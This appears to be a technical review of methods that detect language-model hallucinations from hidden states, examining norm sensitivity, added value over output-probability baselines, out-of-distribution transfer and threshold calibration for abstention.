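EigenScore, the method in *INSIDE*, doesn't need a training domain. The model writes ten answers to the same question, and the method takes the hidden state at the last token of each in a middle layer. It subtracts from each state the average of that state's own entries, then fills a ten-by-ten table with the inner products of every pair of states (multiply matching entries and add them up):

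EigenScore = (1/10) × log det(table + 0.001 × identity matrix)

The determinant, det, is large if the states point in different directions and close to zero if they are nearly the same. The small addition keeps the logarithm finite. A high EigenScore means the answers disagree, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of hallucination.

EigenScore depends on the norm because subtracting each state's own average doesn't remove its length. The table below gives the score for just two answers, with lengths measured after the subtraction.

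| Length of both states | Same direction | At right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.80 | 4.61 |
| 20 | −0.11 | 5.99 |

In this example, disagreement affects the score far more than size does. But larger norms still raise the score, which makes an answer look less reliable. Cheang and colleagues, however, found larger norms for familiar names.

With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, while a measure of how similarly the answers were worded scored 0.75. On TriviaQA, where most answers have one or two words, EigenScore scored 0.83, about the same as perplexity. It did worse in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, averaging 0.48 on mathematics and 0.52 on a test of general knowledge across seven models. Many of those answers were long solutions, and their last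 token may carry little information about the result.

Chen and colleagues also used ReAct's activation cap. For each unit in the second-to-last layer, they kept the values from 3,000 recent tokens and clipped anything in the top or bottom 0.2%. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012, a much smaller gain than ReAct's in image classifiers. It also improved the wording comparison, which doesn't use hidden states, so at least part of the benefit came from changes in the answers.

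### Spread within one answer

Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, therefore looked for a score that works on a single answer. They feed the prompt and the finished answer through a model, take the hidden states of all *m* tokens at one layer, and compute the inner product of every pair:

hidden score = (1/m) × log det(table of inner products)

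Multiplying every hidden state by *c* multiplies each inner product by c². The determinant of the m-by-m table of these products is then multiplied by c²ᵐ, so its logarithm increases by 2m log c. Dividing the logarithm by *m* leaves an increase of 2 log c, regardless of the text's length.

The score can also be split exactly into size and spread. An inner product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

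hidden score = average of log(norm²) + (1/m) × log det(table of cosines)

The first term is an activation norm, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the tokens. The second depends only on the angles.

| Two token states | Size term | Spread term | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| (3, 0) and (2.4, 1.8) | 2.20 | −0.51 | 1.69 |
| (6, 0) and (4.8, 3.6) | 3.58 | −0.51 | 3.07 |

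The last pair is no more spread out than the second, but it has the highest score because its vectors are longer.

Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of hallucination. If norms were 5% smaller, as they are on average for names that LLaMA doesn't know, the score would fall by 0.10 and the text would look more reliable. A massive activation on the first token can change the score by at least as much. If that token's norm is about 200 times the usual one, it adds 0.53 to the score of a 20-token text and 0.11 to that of a 100-token text.

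The hidden score was weak in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58 in three models on passages where people had marked the errors. Their attention score, the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself, reached 0.68 to 0.72. The norm has no direct effect on this score in most current models, because they compute attention from normalised states.

Text length affects the attention score. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the score would be −1.5 for a 10-token text and −3.6 for a 100-token one. Since a high score counts as a sign of hallucination, short texts would look less reliable than long ones.

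Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested what such scores respond to. They fed Llama-3.1-8B templated answers with one fault introduced at a time, such as cutting the answer off early or repeating it with contradictory results. They also tested matrix entropy, which is computed from the same table of inner products. It divides each of the table's eigenvalues (the sizes of its independent components) by their sum, which removes any common change in size, and then measures how evenly the total is spread across them.

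| AUROC, three kinds of question mixed | Cut off early | Repeated with contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Attention score | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different scores detect different kinds of hallucination, but length could explain much of this pattern. The attention score tends to fall as text gets longer, so cutting an answer off tends to raise it and repeating the answer tends to lower it. Matrix entropy tends to rise with length because its maximum is log m. Comparing texts with the same number of tokens would show how much of the pattern remains.

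The direction of the effect isn't settled either. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues) includes a dispersion score, the average distance between the answer's token states and their centre. Like Sriramanan and colleagues' measure, it grows with both size and spread, but here wrong answers scored lower. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dispersion had an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two findings can both be right, because the studies used different texts and only Sriramanan and colleagues included the prompt's tokens. Still, greater spread can't serve as a general warning sign.

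### Changes from layer to layer

Another group of methods follows the hidden state through the network. Wang and colleagues average the states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. Between each pair of neighbouring layers they measure the step, which is the length of the difference between the two averages, and the angle between them. In their tests with Qwen2-7B, right answers had larger steps and smaller angles than wrong ones. They combined the two measures in two ways:

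CoE-R = average of (step ÷ distance from first to last layer − angle ÷ angle from first to last layer)

CoE-C = length of the average of the points (step × cos angle, step × sin angle)

Doubling every hidden state doubles the steps between them but doesn't change the angles. CoE-C therefore doubles, but CoE-R stays the same because it divides the steps by a distance that also doubles.

Across seven models, CoE-C averaged 0.75 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.65 on reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. CoE-R had similar averages except on mathematics, where it averaged 0.69. Most of that gap comes from Qwen1.5-7B, for which CoE-R scored 0.38 and CoE-C scored 0.77.

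Wang and colleagues also tested the steps without the angles, the closest these experiments come to a norm-only baseline. In Llama3-8B, steps alone scored 0.75 on mathematics, slightly above both combined scores, but only 0.56 on reasoning, 0.62 on knowledge and 0.57 on comprehension. A step measures how much the state changes, in direction as well as norm. If the state keeps its direction and its norm grows from 10 to 20, the step is 10. If its norm stays at 10 but it turns by 90°, the step is about 14. The steps also come from averaged vectors, so a difference in length between right and wrong solutions could produce part of the result.

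The second half of D2HScore, called drift, is similar to the steps in CoE, but it averages only the tokens that receive the most attention. Drift scored 0.76 on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B. The final score rescales dispersion and drift to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. Rescaling puts the two on the same scale but doesn't remove the differences in norm between answers.

Ding, Zhu and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. With a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, D2HScore reached 0.93 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 0.98 on reading comprehension, and 0.65 on GSM8K. The errors on the first two tests seem to have been easy to detect, since maximum probability scored 0.88 and 0.92 on them, compared with 0.53 and 0.57 in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that the researchers limited every answer to 1,024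 tokens. A reasoning model can easily reach that limit before it gives an answer, and the check would then mark it wrong. An unfinished answer is much easier to detect than a false one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, looked at whether attention or the feed-forward network causes each change. For each token and layer they do the following:

1. They take the change in the hidden state from the previous layer.
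2. They measure how far this change points towards the hidden state of each token in the context, and convert the results to shares with a softmax.
3. They compare these shares with the attention the token paid to the same tokens. The ICR score is 0 if the two match and grows as they differ.

A low score suggests that attention produced the change, and a high score suggests that the feed-forward network did. The norm still affects the shares because of the softmax. Projections of 1 and 2 give shares of 27% and 73%, but if every hidden state doubles in length, the projections become 2 and 4 and the shares become 12% and 88%.

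On HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers, the score at the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.77 without training. The ICR probe averages the scores over the answer's tokens and feeds one number per layer into a small network trained on labelled answers. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84 on four sets of questions in three models. It beat a probe trained on the hidden states in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and it lost less accuracy when Zhang and colleagues tested it on a different set of questions.

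The next table shows how each untrained score changes when every hidden state is doubled, along with the range of AUROCs its developers report. The tests differ too much to rank the scores by these ranges.

| Score | Effect of doubling every hidden state | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | rises by up to 1.39 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Hidden score | rises by 1.39 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Attention score | none | 0.54–0.72 |
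| CoE-R | none | 0.38–0.84 |
| CoE-C | doubles | 0.55–0.84 |
| D2HScore | both parts double before rescaling | 0.60–0.98 |

### Comparing an answer with altered copies

All these scores depend on the subject as well as on whether the answer is right. Yeats and colleagues measured this with their templates, using multiplication problems, the years of historical events, and counts of a repeated word. The table gives the AUROC for the largest errors, using the best layer in each case.

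| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Matrix entropy, which ignores size, did as well as the hidden score on multiplication but worse on history. The hidden score's size term might explain the gap on history, although the two formulas also weigh the spread differently. Mixing the subjects made both scores almost useless, because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The best layer was 30 for multiplication and 16 for history.

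Their remedy is to compare each answer with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, feed each version through the model and compute

normalised score = (score of the answer − average score of the copies) ÷ standard deviation of the copies' scores

Suppose a multiplication answer has a hidden score of 5.0, and its copies average 5.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A history answer scores 8.0, and its copies average 8.3 with the same standard deviation. Both have a normalised score of −3, so one threshold can work for both. Subtracting the copies' average also removes any change in norm that affects the answer and its copies equally. For example, doubling all the hidden states adds 1.39 to every hidden score but leaves the normalised score at −3.

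For the smallest errors on the mixed questions, this raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89. However, the altered copies sometimes included the right answer. Every small counting error was off by exactly 1, so one of the six copies was always correct. The same was true of about a third of the possible multiplication errors. A correct copy tends to have an unusually low score, which lowers the average and makes the wrong answer stand out. If an answer were off by 300, no copy would be correct.

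The method also assumes that the model has learned the right answer well enough to respond differently to it. If all the dates for an obscure event are equally plausible to the model, the true one won't stand out from those near it. Numbers are easy to alter, but for a name or a place someone would have to supply plausible alternatives. The method takes seven passes through the model instead of one, although it doesn't require generating new text.

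### A score for each token

A single score for a whole answer is of limited use when the answer is several paragraphs long and mostly true. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model writes it.

The models wrote long, detailed answers on subjects including biography, law and science. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities, so the training data contain a fair number of mistakes.

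The probe reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the network:

token score = sigmoid(weights · hidden state + constant)

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. The weights pick out a direction, but the score also depends on the hidden state's length. If the weighted sum is 2 and the constant is −1, the score is 73%, and doubling the hidden state raises it to 95%.

An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, because an average would hide a single wrong token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" might be wrong. But taking the highest score produces more false alarms for longer entities, since each token is another chance for one. If each token of a true entity had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, a one-token entity would be flagged 2% of the time and a five-token one almost 10%.

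On long answers, these probes had an AUROC of 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 in Llama-3.3-70B. They did equally well on medical questions, which they were not trained on. Adding small trainable adapters to the earlier layers raised the AUROC to 0.89 and 0.90, but adapters can change what the model writes. No measure based on the output probabilities exceeded 0.76.

With the adapters, the probe for the larger model caught 72% of invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. In an answer with 40 real entities and 10 invented ones, it would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag about four.

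Results from short questions don't carry over well to long answers. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on one-fact trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many trivia examples they used. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia answers. This calls for caution about the other methods, because their tests mostly give each response a single label.

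The probes can also judge text that another model wrote. When a second model read the answers, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score for its own answers, and larger models made better detectors. The signal therefore can't depend entirely on what the writing model knew. Part of it may come from what the reading model knows, or from the kinds of detail that models tend to invent.

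Trained probes can also detect small errors outside ordinary prose. In slides for a talk on their paper, Yeats and colleagues report probes that detect a wrong value in a tool call (a command the model sends to an outside program). The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Looking for invented entities misses false relations between real ones. In "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", for example, both the person and the city are real. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes had some examples to learn from, but Obeso and colleagues name these errors as the main limitation of their method.

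## Do hidden states add anything to output confidence?

Most studies of hidden-state detectors report how well the detector works alone. But anyone who can read a model's hidden states can usually read its output probabilities too, so a hidden-state signal is worth adding only if it improves on those probabilities.

### Two good scores can be redundant

The AUROC of a second score doesn't show whether adding it to the first will help. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers and five right ones, which makes 20 pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. A score that ranks 17 of these pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.85. If a second score with the same AUROC ranks the same three pairs wrongly, the sum of the two scores will too. If it ranks three other pairs wrongly, the sum may rank all 20 correctly.

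With many answers, the benefit depends on how strongly the two scores correlate among right answers and among wrong ones. The table's figures hold if both scores follow normal distributions and each has an AUROC of 0.85.

| Correlation between the scores | AUROC of the two combined |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.85 |

A weaker score can add more to output confidence than a stronger, more correlated one. A score with an AUROC of 0.65 would raise the combined AUROC to 0.87 if it were uncorrelated with output confidence, but would add nothing if the correlation were 0.37. If the activation norm is a weak score, its value depends mostly on how independent it is of output confidence.

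Hidden states and output confidence inevitably share some information, because the model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with probes that classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Adding the sentence's probability as an input did not consistently improve the probes, and much of that probability could be predicted from the hidden states.

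### A stronger baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, directly measured how much hidden states add to output confidence. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended one, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and supplies its code in a public catalogue. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains a code that isn't in the catalogue, so a real code for some other weakness counts as right. Qwen invented a code in 8% of its answers. On the other task, about 1,750 multiple-choice questions, it was wrong 18% of the time.

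The baseline combines five kinds of information that don't require hidden states:

- the code or letter the model gave
- the form of the answer, such as its length
- the text of the answer
- confidence signals, including token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers
- the prompt

A simple classifier turns each of these into a score, and another classifier combines the five scores. Li and colleagues then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden state about 70% of the way through the network. They read it at the answer letter, or averaged it over the tokens of the codes. Everything else stayed the same, so

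gain = AUROC with all six scores − AUROC with the first five

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, codes | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Used alone, the hidden state works much better on the codes than on multiple choice, but it adds far less to output confidence on the codes. A reader who saw only the "hidden state alone" column would conclude that it adds more on the codes.

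On multiple choice, the original baseline used only the text of the selected option, although Llama's responses usually include a long explanation. Including the full response raised Llama's baseline to 0.769 and reduced its gain to 0.039. Qwen's gain hardly changed because its responses are typically a single letter.

Weakening the baseline had a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding the hidden state rose from 0.03 to 0.26, even though the combined detector got worse. Confidence signals alone had an AUROC of 0.826, almost the same as the hidden state's 0.829. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, combining two such detectors would give 0.849 if their scores had a correlation of about 0.7.

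### Why the gain on the codes is so small

One reason is that the baseline was already at 0.989, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. Measured by how much of the remaining distance to 1 it closed, the hidden state was about equally useful on both tasks. It closed 14% for both models on the codes, and 16% to 17% on multiple choice with the full responses included.

The baseline's high score may also come largely from repeated codes. Qwen's baseline scored 0.983 from the codes alone, without any measure of confidence. Li and colleagues never used the same prompt for both training and testing, but the same code could appear in both, so a classifier could learn which codes Qwen tends to invent. That wouldn't help with codes that were not in the training data.

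They planned a test on unseen codes but couldn't run it, because shared prompts and codes linked 99% of the answers into one group. Instead, they divided the codes into five blocks and tested on one block at a time, judging only the codes in that block. Qwen's baseline dropped to 0.809, and the gain rose to 0.029. This test also changed what counted as an error and which tokens the probe used, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the hidden state adds more when the baseline can't rely on familiar answers.

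In another experiment, Li and colleagues instead improved the probe by rewriting each code as a statement that it exists in the catalogue and reading the hidden state of that statement. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with models that run the same layers several times. On school mathematics problems, answer length and the model's confidence together scored 0.731, hidden states scored 0.745, and all three combined scored 0.797. The gain of 0.066 over length and confidence is larger than any gain in Li and colleagues' main results, but the baseline was narrower than theirs. On a set of logic puzzles, adding prompt length and required proof depth to the baseline reduced the gain on new questions to 0.032, which could be due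 to chance.

### What a single number could add

If the probes in Li and colleagues' tests extracted everything useful from the hidden state, its norm at the same layer and tokens could not produce larger gains than the probes did.

Real probes don't extract all the information in a hidden state. Li and colleagues' main probe computes a weighted sum of the state's entries, which can't reproduce a norm. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have the same norm, but any nonzero weighted sum gives them opposite values. Li and colleagues also tried a small neural network and a method based on decision trees, both of which could approximate a norm. Neither improved much on the original gain for the codes, and both did worse on multiple choice, where the neural network's gain fell to 0.005. With fewer than 2,000 questions, though, a flexible classifier may fail to learn a pattern that it could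 easily use if given it directly.

Nobody has made the direct comparison by adding the norm itself as a sixth score. The best position to measure the norm may also differ from the one Li and colleagues used, because Cheang and colleagues found their norm gap at a person's name in the question, not at the answer. A norm at the name might be more independent of the answer's probability, since the model hasn't yet combined the name with the rest of the question.

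A hidden-state signal that adds little to a full baseline can still be useful, because a probe that only matches repeated sampling could save most of the computation that sampling requires. Li and colleagues' confidence signals required six answers to each question. On multiple choice, the hidden state from one answer did slightly better than the full baseline for Qwen.

### Detectors that may have recognised the task

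A probe can also get a high score by detecting something other than errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines results on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked claims that a supplied text doesn't support. In one example, the model writes that a restaurant has free WiFi, although the supplied data list it as having none. These errors don't come from gaps in the model's knowledge, because the correct information is in the prompt.

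RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. For LLaMA-2-7B, people found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

| Detector | AUROC on all three tasks |
|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.71 |
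| SAPLMA, a neural network trained on hidden states | 0.70 |
| A probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP, two versions | 0.73 and 0.75 |

ReDeEP combines how much a model attends to the supplied text with how much its feed-forward networks change the hidden state. On individual tasks, the first version scored only 0.40 for business descriptions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.64 for questions. It scored higher on the whole collection than on any single task, as one would expect if it mostly distinguished the tasks from one another.

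The business data are in JSON format, which looks very different from ordinary prose. A simple probe on LLaMA's last layer recognised these prompts perfectly. The other detectors could have matched their published scores without detecting any false claims, though this doesn't prove that they used the format.

The next test was to train detectors on RAGTruth and apply them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All figures are AUROCs for LLaMA-2-7B. ReDeEP has settings to tune rather than weights to train.

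| Detector | RAGTruth | From RAGTruth to SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | not given |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Every detector fell to roughly chance. The hidden states did contain some information about errors on SQuAD, since probes trained there reached 0.66 to 0.69 (last column), but the features that probes learned from RAGTruth were of little use for detecting them. Transfer between the three tasks within RAGTruth was nearly as poor, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.65.

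Earlier work had found similar limits. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes that were reliable on their own task but transferred poorly to others. The probes also transferred poorly from errors that people had written into a text to errors that a model had made itself.

### Probes that transferred better

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer. They trained a small network to predict from a middle layer's hidden states whether a model would answer a question correctly. One version uses only the question, so it can make its prediction before the model writes anything, and the other also uses the answer.

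Across three models and four question sets, the question-only version had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87, and the version that also read the answer had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 to 0.81, and the question-only version beat it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the detector on one question set and tested it on another, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer.

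Part of DRIFT's advantage over semantic entropy comes from learning from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, since semantic entropy uses no such labels. Bhatnagar and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the output probabilities or on the text of the question, even though a classifier could learn from the text alone that some subjects are harder for the model. They also acknowledge that DRIFT can't detect errors caused by false training data or faulty reasoning.

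In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each layer and for the first and last three tokens of an answer, to find where in the network the information is. On questions about film roles, the best position in Mistral-7B was the first token at layer 14. In Llama-3-8B, the middle layers were also best, but at the end of the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last layers were best. Using Mistral's best position in the other two models lowered AUROC by about 0.07.

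Their own detector, ACT-ViT, treats the hidden states as an image, with layers as rows and tokens as columns. It passes a shrunken version to a vision transformer, so nobody has to choose which position to probe. It beat the best single-position probe in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.07.

The main baselines were simple statistics of the output probabilities, such as the average or lowest probability of the answer's tokens. In an appendix, Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report results for LOS-Net, a network trained on the output probabilities. The table averages the AUROCs over the three models, using the best simple statistic for each model.

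| Dataset | Best simple statistic | LOS-Net | ACT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, judging film reviews | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Movies, questions about film roles | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

ACT-ViT beats the simple statistics by an average of 0.20, but it beats LOS-Net by only 0.08. So more than half of the apparent advantage of hidden states disappears when a trained model is also used on the output probabilities. ACT-ViT's lead over LOS-Net is still substantial on HotpotQA, and it isn't clear how much higher the two would score if combined.

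The evidence on long answers has the same gap. Han, Band and colleagues trained lightweight probes to judge facts in long text (*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, 2025). According to Li and colleagues, the paper compares the probes' accuracy and compute use with those of methods that sample several answers. That comparison doesn't measure what the probes would add to a combined baseline.

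### Different baselines and different tests

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different things of their detectors.

| Study | What the hidden states had to beat | Were the two combined? | How the hardest test differed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | a trained combination of five kinds of information | yes | different blocks of codes |
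| Dubanowska and colleagues | a rule based on the type of task | no | another task or dataset |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | semantic entropy and another hidden-state method | no | another set of questions |
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | simple statistics and LOS-Net | no | another dataset or model |

"Another dataset" can mean a large change or a small one. All four of DRIFT's question sets ask for facts without supplying a text, and GPT-4o marked the answers in each, so a probe that learned to detect missing knowledge on one set could reasonably work on the others. Going from RAGTruth to SQuAD changes the prompt format, the answer length and how the researchers identified errors. In both of these datasets, a wrong answer usually means that the model misread a text rather than that it lacked a fact.

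ACT-ViT's test on unseen datasets was easier than it sounds, because the detector had already seen each dataset with other models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues held out one combination of model and dataset at a time and trained on the other 14. The detector could therefore have learned from the other two models what errors on that kind of question look like. It beat the best simple statistic in 13 of the 15 cases, but the test didn't include LOS-Net.

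*PARALLAX* (2026) gives further evidence that the choice of test matters. It reports that four of six widely used test collections were built in a way that raised AUROCs by up to 0.43. This happens when a model processes a prepared answer instead of writing its own. Once this effect was controlled for, most established detectors scored close to chance. SAPLMA and DRIFT still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

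## Can such a signal decide when a model should abstain?

AUROC measures how well a signal ranks questions. A working system has to choose whether to answer each question as it arrives, so it needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal.

### A threshold from the costs

Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −4 and an abstention 0, as in the image experiment where abstention emerged without a threshold. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected reward from answering is

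p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

This is above 0 only when *p* is above 80%. More generally, the system should answer when

p > (cost of a wrong answer + value of abstaining) ÷ (cost of a wrong answer + value of a right answer)

If a wrong answer scores only −1, the threshold for answering drops to 50%. If it scores −4 and each refusal scores −0.5, because users get annoyed and leave, the threshold is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 70%. Even when abstaining scores 0, a needless refusal loses the +1 that the system would have earned by answering.

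This rule requires a probability, and an activation norm isn't one. A norm of 97 could correspond to a 90% chance that the answer is right in one model and a 30% chance in another.

### From a norm to a probability

Calibration supplies the missing link. One takes held-out questions, meaning questions with known answers that played no part in building the detector, and runs the model on them. One then sorts them by norm and counts how many answers are right in each band. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions, with rewards of +1, −4 and 0:

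| Norm | Questions | Right | Share right | Coverage down to this band | Risk | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 or more | 200 | 180 | 90% | 20% | 10% | 100 |
| 100 to 104 | 300 | 225 | 75% | 50% | 19% | 25 |
| 96 to 100 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 80% | 27% | −275 |
| Below 96 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100% | 36% | −775 |

The coverage and risk columns form a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate rises as the system answers more questions. With a useless signal, the curve would be flat at 36%.

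The system should answer a band of questions only if its accuracy on that band is above 80%, the break-even point, which puts the threshold at 104. With a threshold of 100, it would answer half the questions and get 81% of them right overall, but only 75% in the second band, so answering that band's 300 questions would lose 75 points. If a wrong answer lost 1 point instead of 4, the best threshold would be 96.

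Each band also needs enough questions to give a reliable estimate of accuracy. If the model gets 180 out of 200 right, its true accuracy in that band is probably between 86% and 94%, but if it gets 18 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could easily be below 80%.

Calibration must also match the mix of questions in use. In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait et al. (2024) trained small networks to predict, from the hidden states of the question alone, whether a model would answer wrongly. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, the networks were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers balanced the training data so that about half the answers were wrong. Suppose such a detector gives a question an 80% chance of a wrong answer. If half of all answers are wrong, errors are four times as common as right answers at that score. But if the model gets only one in ten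 questions wrong in use, right answers are nine times as common overall, so the ratio of errors to right answers at that score becomes 4 to 9, and the chance of an error is only 31%.

### A hundred questions about popular subjects

Even a well-calibrated familiarity signal can remove only some of the errors. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, LLaMA's answers about the most popular people were 52% correct, 34% unassociated hallucinations and 14% associated ones. Suppose a system gets 100 such questions and abstains whenever a detector flags its answer, and the detector flags 90% of the unassociated hallucinations and 10% of everything else.

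| | Correct | Unassociated | Associated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52 | 34 | 14 | 100 |
| Flagged | 5.2 | 30.6 | 1.4 | 37.2 |
| Still answered | 46.8 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 62.8 |

The system still answers about 63 questions, and its error rate falls from 48% to about 25%. Nearly four in five of the remaining errors are associated hallucinations, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.

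Whether this is good enough again depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 4, abstaining on the flagged questions raises the total reward from −140 to −17, but refusing every question would earn 0. Answering the unflagged questions beats refusing them all only if the penalty is less than about 2.9 times the reward for a right answer. Even a perfect familiarity detector, which flagged all 34 unassociated hallucinations and nothing else, would leave the system answering 66 questions and getting 14 wrong. That is an accuracy of 79%, just short of the 80% needed to break even when the penalty is 4.

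The hypothetical detector is about as good as the best probes in Cheang and colleagues' tests, and the plain norm would probably do worse. Suppose that unfamiliar names have norms 5% smaller on average, and that norms vary by 5% within each group. Nobody has measured this variation. A threshold that flags 10% of familiar names would flag only 39% of unfamiliar ones. The system would answer 80 questions, and the error rate would fall from 48% to 42%.

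The same detector leaves a much higher error rate when the subjects are obscure. For the least popular people, about 5 answers in 100 are correct, 94 are unassociated hallucinations and 1 is an associated hallucination. The detector flags 85 of these questions, but 10 of the remaining 15 answers are wrong. A 25% error rate measured on famous people would therefore be a serious underestimate for obscure ones, even though the detector's accuracy on each kind of answer hasn't changed.

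### What makes a threshold go wrong

A threshold can fail while the signal still ranks questions well. Suppose a new prompt template raises every norm in the invented calibration table by 4. The questions stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the threshold of 104 now accepts everything that used to measure 100 or more, and the total reward falls from 100 to 25. Published AUROCs can't reveal this problem, because researchers usually compute them within one template. Massive activations make large shifts plausible, since adding a start token can change which token has them.

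A change of language could do the same, because a name in another script may split into more tokens, or rarer ones, which would alter its norm whether or not the model knows the person. Directions in activation space may carry over between languages better than norms do. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that the proportion of features it shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. This is encouraging for a probe, but Anthropic's example was the concept of smallness, not familiarity with a name.

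A new subject area can change both the signal and the mix of errors. One version of Alnuhait and colleagues' detector, trained on several sets of questions together, averaged 65% accuracy. Another, trained on three models together, averaged 71% but had limited success on models it had not seen. The researchers chose those three models partly because their hidden states are the same size. A probe's weights can't be applied to a hidden state of a different size. A norm can be computed for any size, which is convenient but also makes it possible to misapply an old threshold to a new model.

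Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, seems less disruptive, at least for directions. *Two Refusals or One?* compared the directions associated with two kinds of refusal in a Llama model before and after quantisation, and found that their geometry was mostly preserved. Activation norms could change even if directions don't, so a threshold on the norm would still need checking.

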